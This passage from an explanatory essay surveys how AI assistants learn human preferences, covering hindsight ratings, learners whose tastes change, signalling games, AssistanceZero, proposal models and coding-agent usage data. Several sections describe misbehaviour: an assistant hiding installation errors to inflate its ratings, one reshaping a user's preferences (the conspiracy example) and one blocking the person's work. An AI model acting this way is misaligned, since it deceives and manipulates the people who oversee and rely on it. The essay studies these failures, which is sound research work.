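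Even in hindsight, customers find out only about the option they picked. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot with hindsight training recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer bought the expensive one, which met the requirement, so their hindsight rating would probably have been good. By the researchers' measure, the purchase was worth 770 / 950, or 0.81, when the right advice would have made it worth 1. People who buy nothing learn even less, since they don't find out whether they passed up a suitable product.

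### Judging what one can't see

An evaluator can also be wrong about the past. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people who compare two completed trajectories but see only part of each. They model the person as Boltzmann-rational about the expected reward given what the person saw, as in the mud example. Ordinary RLHF ignores the difference between the trajectory and the person's view of it, so it trains the assistant to do whatever looks best.

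One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the person reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppresses them. If it fails with the messages suppressed, the log shows nothing, just as if the assistant had never tried.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 (because it is harder to repair) and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Installing openly is then worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0. If the person sees a silent log and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it hides a failure, they value the log at −0.6, so hiding errors appears to them to be worth 2.7 on average. Hiding errors looks better to them than installing openly unless they are more than 83 percent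 sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

Lang and colleagues name two ways an assistant can go wrong here. In deceptive inflation, it looks better by making the person overestimate its performance more, for example by hiding errors. In overjustification, it makes the person underestimate its performance less, but does worse in the process. An example is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss next steps with their advisor.

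They prove that, if the same events always look the same to the person, an assistant that gives up the best behavior to look better must do at least one of the two. How good the assistant looks, minus how good it is, equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This assistant looks better and is worse than one that behaves in the best way, so the difference is larger, which means that the overestimate is higher or the underestimate is lower. Neither change has to involve the assistant's own mistakes, because it can also benefit from hiding bad luck, or from giving up some performance to advertise good luck.

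If the assistant's designers know exactly what the person believes after each observation, they can account for what the person couldn't see by including those beliefs in the likelihood. In four small tests where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behavior, this correction found the best behavior in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that slightly wrong assumptions about the beliefs cause only slight errors in the learned reward, as long as exact knowledge of the beliefs would have been enough to identify the reward.

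Knowing what the person knew when they gave feedback often isn't enough to determine their preferences. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so their feedback depends only on an average of the rewards for the two cases. A reward that greatly favors successes with errors suppressed fits all the feedback, and an assistant with that reward would suppress errors. The rewards that fit the feedback here lead to different best behaviors, unlike those left by potential shaping, which all led to the same one.

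Hindsight helps with this problem to the extent that the outcome reveals what was hidden. People discover a failed installation when they try to run the software, but they may never learn about the cheaper dishwasher.

### What waiting costs

One reason not to always wait for the outcome is that far fewer people will give feedback. A customer might rate a conversation before closing the window, but few will come back a week later, and those who do may be the ones with a complaint.

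A small number of late ratings can be more useful than any number of early ones. Given how much individual ratings varied in the shopping study, ten hindsight ratings of each chatbot would identify the better one about 96 percent of the time. The immediate ratings were very slightly higher for the worse one. If that small difference was real, collecting more of them would only have made the researchers more confident in the wrong answer. Late feedback is most useful when early feedback is biased, because collecting more data reduces noise but not bias.

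Luck is a different problem. Suppose the robot crosses the rug, leaves mud despite only a 5% chance of doing so, and gets an angry reaction. If it treats the anger as disapproval of crossing, it will take the detour from now on. But the person is angry about the mud, so the robot should learn that mud lowers the outcome's value to them by 6. Crossing the rug is then worth 2 − 0.05 × 6, or 1.7, which is still better than the detour at 1. Feedback on an outcome is good evidence of how much the person likes that outcome. To judge the action, the assistant has to average over all the outcomes it could have led to, which requires knowing how likely each one was.

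Delayed feedback is also harder to match to an action. In the bowling game, trainers' signals came a few seconds after the throw, and a suitable delay window was enough to link each signal to its throw. But a complaint in the evening could refer to any of several hundred things a household robot did that day. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about a particular purchase. An assistant can do the same by asking a specific question later, but it has to guess which action a spontaneous complaint is about.

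Nor is it obvious how long to wait. Liang and colleagues prove that if hindsight covers N steps after the conversation, the measured difference in utility between two assistants is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. For γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. Someone who cares about the distant future would have to wait much longer, and in the meantime the assistant goes on acting without the feedback.

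Simulated outcomes avoid most of the delay, but they work only where somebody can predict the outcome reasonably well. You can easily look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but not whether a person will be glad they changed careers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may fail when consequences unfold over many stages.

In practice, an assistant can often collect both early and late feedback, so I wouldn't reduce the question to a choice between them.

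When a person lowers their rating after learning the outcome, the change shows that they had expected something else. The assistant learns from this both what they think of the result and that its explanation misled them.

### People who are still learning what they like

Showing people the outcome helps when they know what they want but not what will happen. Sometimes they don't know what they want either. For example, few people can tell whether they like durian, a strong-smelling fruit, before trying it.

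The assistive multi-armed bandit of Chan and colleagues is a simple model of this. In each round, the person suggests one of several options, the robot decides which one they get, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees the suggestions but not the rewards.

Early suggestions deserve less weight because they are based on little experience. Suppose a person is choosing between two teas, and either is equally likely to be the better one. They enjoy 80 percent of the cups they drink of the better tea and 40 percent of the other. After trying each tea a few times, they pick the one they have enjoyed more often, or toss a coin if it's a tie.

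| Cups of each tea so far | Probability that the next choice is the better tea | Likelihood ratio for the chosen tea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 33 |

The first choice provides no evidence, while the same choice after ten cups of each has a ratio of 33. An assistant that assumed the person had known their tastes from the beginning would give both choices the same weight.

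Repeated choices can add little evidence about which option is better. Suppose a person tries each tea once and from then on always picks the tea with the best record so far. If tea A was good and tea B was bad on the first try, B's record stays at zero, and the person never orders it again. Even if the assistant watches them choose A for years, the ratio in favor of A being the better tea never rises above about 4.7. An assistant that assumed the person knew their own taste and picked the better tea 90 percent of the time would multiply that ratio by 9 for every cup, bringing it above three billion after ten cups.

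Chan and colleagues prove that this mistake can be permanent. Their robot always provides the option that the person has suggested most often. If the person knows what they like and only slips occasionally, the total loss stays finite however long the task lasts. But if the person is still learning and always suggests the best option so far, the robot and the person can settle on a bad option and never leave it.

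The robot can remedy this if the person suggests the option with the best record more often than any other. It has the person try every option from time to time, at a rate that gradually falls towards zero, and otherwise provides the option they suggest most often. The person's records become accurate, so they come to suggest the best option most often, and the average loss per round goes to zero.

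The suggestions also have to carry enough information. If the robot is to pick the wrong one of N options with probability at most f, the person's suggestions must contain at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. For 16 options and a 10 percent error rate, this is 2.6 bits, so three yes-or-no answers would be the bare minimum.

This explains why someone who does better alone can be harder to help. A person who sticks with an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one does poorly alone. In the tea example, they would drink the worse tea a quarter of the time forever, because one bad cup is enough to drive them away from the better one. But the robot can infer exactly how each cup was from the suggestion that follows it. It can therefore reconstruct every result and, because it doesn't have to follow the suggestions, use the best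 known learning strategy. A more sensible person weighs the whole record before switching, so one suggestion reveals much less about the latest result.

The suggestions work as a code for "good" and "bad", which makes the result less surprising. The result also depends on the robot's power to overrule the suggestions. When the person's choices always take effect, each uninformed switch does some harm, and Chan and colleagues found the strategy less attractive.

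They simulated 50 rounds with four options and several kinds of learner, and measured how much a robot's help changed the total reward:

| How the person learns | Robot knows how they learn | Robot assumes they already know their tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Usually picks the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
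| Favors options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot ignored the person's learning, results were worse than with no help for four of the five kinds of learner. (The small loss in the last row of the middle column comes from imperfect training, since the robot could have just followed the suggestions.) Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm, but a robot trained for the second kind of learner improved results for all of the first four.

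When the robot could choose between acting and letting the person act, it developed a pattern of first giving the person experience of every option, then watching what they chose, and finally acting on what it had seen. For the rug robot, that might mean taking each route for a few days before asking which one the person prefers. The robot learns nothing about the person's preferences in the first stage, but the person's answer is more useful because they have experienced every route.

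All of these people were simple programs, and their options were unrelated. Real tastes carry over from one option to another, so someone who dislikes one smoky tea will be wary of the next. Chan and colleagues also found their robots' strategies by training a neural network on simulated people, which avoids the hardest part of the problem. An assistant that reasoned explicitly would need a probability distribution over both the person's tastes and their current beliefs about those tastes. Nobody has data on how people learn in most of the situations where an assistant would help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) returns to the problem.

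### When the preferences themselves change

So far we have assumed that the person's preferences stay the same while their knowledge grows. But people's preferences also change, and an assistant that treats θ as fixed will rely on old evidence for too long.

Suppose someone approved the plain rug route last year and picks the detour today. Last year's approval is evidence of 109 to 1 that they don't mind the rug. If the assistant treats preferences as fixed, its probability that they mind is now 0.03. If it allows a 10 percent chance that their view has since been redrawn, with even odds of minding or not, the probability is 0.19. An assistant that expects change therefore learns faster from recent feedback, but it also gives more weight to an ordinary mistake. Events between the two choices can help it tell a change of view from a mistake. If the person switched to the detour right after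 finding mud on the rug, new information is a more likely explanation than a mistake.

But better inference doesn't settle which preferences the assistant should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant may know exactly what Alice wanted both times and still not know which request to follow.

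In their model, θ can change at every step, and how it changes may depend on what the assistant does. (Their θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions, so it is broader than preferences alone.) They compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count. These are the main ones:

| Whose evaluation counts | Why one might choose it | Difficulty |
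|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | People refine their views over time | Earlier objections to the assistant's influence don't count |
| The person at the start | There seems to be no reason to change them | It can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the assistant | It leaves room for natural change | The assistant can't help them improve on that, and some bad influence remains |
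| The person now, looking one step ahead | It rules out slow manipulation | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the assistant is less capable |
| One chosen version of the person | Everything has a single standard | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
| Every version the person could become | Nobody ends up worse off | Often the only acceptable action is to do nothing |

The first difficulty arises with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would become a believer and want more if he saw them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one 100. If an assistant adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is positive from the third exposure onward, so the assistant turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

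Following a person's initial preferences would protect Bob, but not Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he is.

The second row of the table shows a problem with hindsight feedback. Asking people afterwards protects them against false predictions, but not against an assistant that changes what they value. A chatbot could sell a television without 8K and persuade the customer that resolution had never mattered. The customer would be satisfied both before and after the outcome. The shopping study couldn't detect this, because the researchers set the requirement and kept it fixed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF already resembles this rule, since people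 compare answers after reading them, and an answer can flatter or persuade them before they judge it.

Some researchers avoid the issue by assuming that the assistant has no influence on the person's preferences. In their learning guarantees, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences differ from round to round, but assume that the whole sequence is fixed before play begins.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' proposal. The assistant may act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among those, it should pick one that no other option beats under all of those sets. If the person may or may not come to object to the rug route, the detour is allowed because it is worth 1 either way, while doing nothing is worth 0. Always taking the rug route is not allowed, because it would be worth −4 to someone who objects.

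The two possible versions of Bob disagree so strongly that only doing nothing passes the test. The same would happen in many real cases, including some where most people would want help. Therapists and teachers influence what people value, often for the better, and people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues hope that assistants can reach similar compromises. But where no action passes the test, they think designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

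## Who acts first, and how that changes what a choice says

The people in most of these examples chose for the sake of the result, taking the detour to save the rug or pressing the button to stop the robot. But someone who acts first and knows that the assistant is watching also has to think about what it will conclude from their choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of teaching a robot to make coffee. Making a cup as efficiently as possible is a poor lesson. A person who wants to teach the robot might also show it where the spare coffee is kept and what to do when the pot has been on the hot plate too long. If the robot mistook the lesson for the person's normal routine, it might wrongly conclude that they prefer to include these extra steps.

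### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a small game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what they made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to all values of θ.

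A person who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item they prefer. Two paperclips are worth 2θ, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is worth 1, so one of each is optimal only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects people to act this way takes two paperclips to mean that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

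Someone with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips. If they make two paperclips, those are worth 1.04 and the robot's 90 paperclips are worth 46.80, for a total of 47.84. If they make one of each, their own items are worth 1 and the robot's are worth 50, for a total of 51. By making one of each, they lose 0.04 on their own move and gain 3.2 on the robot's.

In general, the total is 92θ after two paperclips, 92(1 − θ) after two staples and 51 after one of each. The person should therefore make one of each whenever

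41/92 < θ < 51/92

or roughly between 0.446 and 0.554. An action that is almost never the best one in isolation becomes a signal that the person is nearly indifferent.

The robot's best responses to this person are the same as before, so in this game a robot with the wrong model of people still acts correctly. But it wrongly takes one of each as proof that θ is exactly 0.5. It then gives every other value a probability of zero, so no later evidence can change its estimate.

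Signalling also helped in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation task. A simulated expert who acted only for themselves went to the place with the highest reward, and the robot learned where that was but little else. A demonstration chosen to teach passed through both high-reward areas and gave the robot a more accurate estimate of the rewards. The researchers conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert behavior to communicate.

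### Mistaking an ordinary action for a signal

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example where the wrong assumption about signalling does change the robot's behavior. A person and a robot build one of two shapes out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each block is worth 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

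Someone who wants the wide shape and ignores the robot has to put their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so they put it at the side half the time. A side block therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the wide shape, even if people never make mistakes. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for the wide shape, the side block raises this only to 0.4, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person had put their own block on top, the robot would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, a person who wants that shape cannot get it.

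If the robot assumes that the person is signalling, it instead reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape could just as easily have put their block on top, which would have avoided any confusion. It concludes that a block at the side must mean the wide shape, so it puts the last block at the side too.

The researchers derive this convention from a person who ignores the robot and a robot that expects this but sometimes responds badly. They then work out which block gets each kind of person the best average response from that robot. The final robot interprets the person's block as chosen this way. One round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of strategies if each goal has its own actions and signalling never lowers the person's reward. The paperclip game fails both conditions, because it has infinitely many values of θ for three actions, and signalling slightly lowers the person's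 reward.

How much the robot should infer from a block also depends on how carefully the person chooses. With an initial probability of 0.25 for the wide shape and β = 1 for both the person and the imagined robot, a side block still has a ratio of only about 2.0. If the person chooses more carefully, with β = 5, the ratio is about 18.

The robot's assumption can be wrong in either direction. The next table gives the average reward at an initial probability of 0.25, if that probability is accurate and nobody makes mistakes.

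| | Person signals | Person doesn't signal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes signalling | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Robot assumes no signalling | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The 1.25 comes from people who want the tall shape but happen to start at the side. The robot mistakes this for a signal and completes the wrong shape. It should therefore treat the block as a signal only if it estimates at least a one in three chance that the person is signalling. If its initial probability for the wide shape were 0.01, that threshold would be about 98 percent.

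*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* acknowledges that earlier researchers doubted such robots were useful for this reason. It argues that a robot that looks for signals responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. I think this is right for someone who uses the robot often enough to learn how it interprets them. The added control is less help to a first-time user who has just watched the robot finish the wrong shape. The researchers tested their method only in simulations of this block-building task, which can't show how many people would signal.

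### Questions that can wait

In the paperclip game, the robot does all its learning before it acts. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares this arrangement with an assistant that learns while acting. Such an assistant can postpone a question until the answer matters and plan around future feedback.

Suppose the rug robot can use a side door that is open 80 percent of the time. Going through the door avoids the rug and is worth 2 to anybody. If the door is shut, the robot has to choose between the detour, worth 1, and the rug route, worth −4 to someone who minds and 2 to someone who doesn't. The robot considers both kinds of person equally likely, and asking a question annoys the person, which subtracts 0.3.

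| When the robot asks about the rug | Average value |
|---|---|
| Before setting off | 1.60 |
| Never | 1.80 |
| Only if it finds the door shut | 1.84 |

Once the robot finds the door shut, the answer is worth 0.5, which is more than the penalty for asking. Before the robot sets off, the answer is worth only 0.1 on average, because the robot will probably never need it. A robot that had to ask all its questions in advance would therefore do better not to ask this one.

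The robot can also plan around an answer it expects later. If the person will be home in ten minutes, the robot can carry its load to the edge of the rug, since that part of the trip is the same whatever they say.

Collecting feedback in advance makes it hard to know what to ask, and hard for the person to know what to provide. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, point out that when learning and acting are separate phases, the needs of the acting phase can't guide the questions asked in the learning phase. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, note that people often have to supply rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they are least certain what information would help.

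Planning for future feedback takes a lot of computation, but two results simplify it. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues with showing that if the person's way of behaving is fixed, finding the best assistant is a single-agent planning problem in which θ is a hidden part of the world (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a related result for when the person's strategy also has to be worked out. In an optimal pair of strategies, the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its probabilities for θ, so it doesn't have to store the history that led to them.

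### Learning while building a house

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant has to infer the plan of a house while helping to build it. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. A correct placement or removal adds 1 to the reward, and an incorrect one subtracts 1. The assistant can begin before it has inferred much of the plan, because some of the work, such as digging the foundation, requires little knowledge of it, though the final decorations require a lot.

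The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns by trial and error. Assistants trained with several versions of it built between 0 and 7 percent of the house. Early in training, most of the blocks an assistant places or breaks are wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks seemed to help slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then prevent the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

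Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. This kind of search requires the reward for each move and what happens next. In the building task, the reward depends on the hidden plan, and what happens next depends on what the person does. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both from everything that has happened so far. The network predicts the plan as the probability of every type of block at each position in the grid. It also outputs possible moves for the assistant and an estimate of the total reward still to come. The search uses all of these to choose an action, and its results help train the network. This assistant built 27 percent of the house.

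Training also required a simulated player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. They compared several ways of imitating these people. Simulated players trained only to maximise reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. Those that copied the recordings predicted people best but built too slowly, finishing at most 71 percent of the house in 20 minutes, compared with 95 percent for people. A player that combined copying with search predicted slightly less accurately but finished 91 percent, and the researchers used it for their main comparisons.

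The recordings also suggest that these five people probably didn't change their behavior much to signal to the helper. A model trained on people building alone predicted the sessions with a helper almost as well as a model trained on those sessions, with a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 2.15 compared with 2.06. If people acted very differently with a helper, the first model should have predicted those sessions poorly. However, the models may have missed subtle signals.

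With the new simulated player, AssistanceZero reduced the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the human helper saved only about four actions. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested both assistants with people. Each participant built the same house once for practice, then four more times in random order: alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how well it learned from corrections.

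This shows that an assistant can learn a complicated preference from ordinary actions during a task, at least when the person has a fixed plan in front of them. Participants saw the house as a transparent blueprint, so they never had to decide what they wanted. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by RLHF, partly because evaluators would struggle to judge a single action such as moving left instead of up.

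### Two learners and a shared code

AssistanceZero trains with a simulated player whose habits stay the same. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let the person and the assistant learn together over T rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant then responds after seeing the action but not the preference. Both receive the same reward. The assistant sees the size of the reward but not what a different response would have earned.

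The person's actions can therefore come to work as a code, and the two have to learn it while also trying to earn reward. To measure how well they do, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define assistance regret as

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (total reward earned)

One strategy in the pair specifies which action the person takes for each preference, and the other specifies how the assistant responds to each action. The best pair is the one that would have earned the most reward over all T rounds, judged with full knowledge of the preferences. The researchers measure regret against a fraction α of that total, with α set to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If regret grows more slowly than T, the players' average reward therefore approaches or exceeds about 63 percent of the best pair's average.

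The reason for accepting 63 percent is computational. Suppose the person has three buttons, which affect nothing by themselves, and a hundred possible preferences. Each of the assistant's responses satisfies some of these preferences. The best code assigns to the buttons the three responses that together satisfy the most preferences. Finding this code is the maximum coverage problem, for which no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 percent of the optimum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The learning version of the result relies on a similar assumption. An efficient algorithm can achieve 63 percent because responses overlap, so each one added to the code contributes less than it would have earlier.

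In the algorithms that achieve this, the person works out a good joint plan from past preferences and changes it rarely. The assistant keeps a separate record for each of the person's actions and adapts quickly when a response stops working. The total regret is roughly the joint plan's regret plus what the assistant loses while adapting after each change.

Without any prior agreement, the regret grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss per round falls as T^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which a sequence of the person's actions specifies the assistant's new strategy, the regret grows as √T, and the same reduction takes only 100 times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, and nobody knows whether the players can reach it without the code.

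No real person would carry out these calculations, so the results describe what two ideal learners could achieve. They still suggest that it makes sense for the person to keep their habits steady and for the assistant to do most of the adapting.

The guarantees can fail if preferences react to what the players do. Suppose there are three possible preferences and two buttons, and the players earn one point whenever the assistant guesses the preference. A fixed code that covers the two most common preferences succeeds in at least two thirds of the rounds. But an opponent who knows how both players learn can always pick a preference that the players will identify with probability at most one half. The players then lose at least one sixth of a point per round compared with the best fixed code (α = 1), however long they play. This result assumes a deliberately hostile opponent, so it doesn't rule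 out learning when a person's tastes shift because of what an assistant shows them.

### When the assistant proposes first

Many assistants act first, suggesting an edit or a plan that the person then accepts or rejects. In the off-switch game, a rational person's answer to such a proposal shows whether it is better than doing nothing. But people also reject proposals they would have liked, and De Peuter and Kaski model one possible reason, that the person misunderstands the problem.

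In their model, the person first thinks of an action of their own, by a version of the Boltzmann formula. They then compare it with the assistant's advice and switch with probability

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q(advice) − Q(own action))))

Q is again the expected total reward, but calculated from the person's view of the problem, which may be wrong. The assistant keeps probabilities for both the person's preferences and their biases, and revises them together after each of the person's actions.

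One of De Peuter and Kaski's test problems is planning a day trip. Suppose an assistant suggests adding a park. This would improve the plan by 2 for someone who likes parks and make it worse by 1 for someone who doesn't care about them. Half of all people overestimate the walk to the park, which makes the suggestion look worse to them by 3. At β = 1, the probabilities of rejecting it are as follows:

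| | Judges the walk correctly | Overestimates the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Likes parks | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Doesn't care about parks | 0.73 | 0.98 |

An assistant that ignores the bias treats a rejection as 6.1 to 1 evidence that the person doesn't care about parks. If the assistant accounts for the bias, the ratio is only 2.0 to 1, and the rejection is equally strong evidence that the person overestimates the walk. The assistant can separate the two explanations by suggesting a park next door. If the walk no longer matters, acceptance is about 3.3 to 1 evidence that the person likes parks.

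De Peuter and Kaski's assistant plans its advice with a search that accounts for how much each possible reaction would reveal. In simulations of the day trip and of managing a shop's inventory, people it advised earned more reward than they did under methods that first learned the reward and then took over the decisions. Allowing for biases also improved the results. A hybrid that could both advise and act did better still, but the person lost some of their ability to veto bad decisions. Advice works well partly because of that veto, which lets an uncertain assistant make bold suggestions when it would have to be cautious if it acted alone.

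The simulations can't show that the assistant would identify real people's biases. De Peuter and Kaski cite earlier work proving that observed behavior isn't always enough to separate a person's biases from their preferences.

Someone with an accurate view of the problem may still reject a good proposal because checking it is too much work. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the example of a sweeping rewrite of a program, which might improve the code but take too long to inspect. They model the probability of acceptance as

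P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (ΔV − ρ × g(d))))

ΔV is how much better the proposed version is for the person than the current one, and d is the distance between the two versions. The function g converts this distance into a burden, ρ is how much the person minds that burden, and κ plays the role of β.

Suppose a rewrite has distance 3, g(d) is d², and κ is 1. The rewrite is worth 6 to someone who wants the program restructured and 0 to someone who doesn't. At ρ = 0.5, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 5.4 in favor of not wanting the restructuring. At ρ = 1, the ratio is only 1.05, because even people who want the program restructured reject the rewrite 95 percent of the time. Acceptance is strong evidence of wanting it in both cases, with likelihood ratios above 70. This assumes that large changes make people more inclined to say no. If someone approves large edits without reading them,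 their acceptance is weak evidence of what they want.

The assistant therefore needs to learn ρ, and the proposals people are most likely to accept are not the best ones for learning it. The figures below use an example from Zhu and colleagues in which the gain in value equals the distance, with ρ = 0.5 and the same g and κ. The last column is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the assistant can estimate ρ from one answer.

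| Distance of the proposal | Probability of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

A small edit takes so little effort to check that the answer hardly depends on ρ, while almost everyone rejects a very large one. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the person is more likely to reject the proposal than accept it at the most informative distance.

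An assistant that only tries to get its next proposal accepted will miss such opportunities. Zhu and colleagues built an assistant that looks two proposals ahead and considers how each possible answer would change its beliefs. They tested it on a simulated task with four branches, where the assistant had five proposals to help the user reach the end of the branch they wanted. When proposals were hard to check, it succeeded in 51.5 percent of runs. A version that learned about the user but looked only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5 percent, and one that knew the user's preferences and limits from the start succeeded in 99 percent. When proposals were easier to check, planning ahead gave no advantage.

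In another task, the assistant had only two proposals and could use the first to find out which of two goals the user preferred. It did so every time and reached the preferred goal in 81.5 percent of runs. Another assistant also looked two steps ahead but didn't consider how the first answer would change its beliefs. It never tested the user's preference and succeeded in 55.5 percent of runs. The difference in value was small (4.73 compared with 4.54) because the wrong goal was nearly as good. All the users in these experiments were simulated and followed the same formula that the assistant assumed, so it is still unknown whether distance is a good measure of how hard a real edit is to check.

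In both models, the person judges each proposal without considering what the assistant will propose next. But a person who expects a better offer has a reason to reject an acceptable one. Suppose the robot in the paperclip game offers to make 90 paperclips, and the person's θ is 0.52. The offer is worth 46.8 to them, so they would accept it if the alternative were nothing. If they expect the robot to offer 50 paperclips and 50 staples after a refusal, they should refuse. A robot that doesn't account for this expectation would conclude that paperclips are worth nothing to them, and it might then offer 90 staples.

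## Interruptions, edits and follow-up messages to language-model agents

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on someone's computer. It may spend an hour on a single request, and the person can react at almost any point. Each kind of reaction may reflect a preference, but it can also have other causes.

| Reaction | When it arrives | What the person has seen by then | Reasons besides preference |
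|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before an action | A proposed command or plan | Habit, hurry, trust in the agent |
| Interruption | During the work | Whatever has scrolled past | A slow agent, a forgotten fact, a wish to take over |
| Correction in the next message | After the agent stops | The reply, and perhaps a test of the result | A new fact, a change of mind, an instruction the agent ignored |
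| Edit | After delivery | The finished draft | An error, or news that came after the request |
| Abandonment | At any time | Anything from one line to the whole result | Success, lack of time, a better tool |

Abandonment is probably the hardest signal to interpret because, like other kinds of silence, it can have opposite explanations. It is also easy to miss. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. A language model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If abandoned sessions made up 30 percent of the total but were missing from the dataset, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 51.2. But someone who closes the window may have found their answer, so zero may be too low.

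### Who approves and who interrupts

The most detailed usage data comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In this study, a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn takes about 45 seconds. The study measures how often users interrupt a turn and how often they choose full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission.

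People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with around ten sessions.

Experienced users approve fewer actions than new users but don't interrupt less, so greater satisfaction probably doesn't explain the fewer approvals. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

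A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose experienced users chose auto-approval more often than new users, but both groups interrupted at the same rate with it and at the same rate without it. For the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 percent, users would have to interrupt 21 percent of auto-approved turns and only 1 percent of the others. (This treats the share of sessions as if it were the share of turns.) Such a big difference seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more often with or without auto-approval. They may give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

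The rise in auto-approval has other explanations. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission by default, so some users may just have taken a while to change the setting. And people who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

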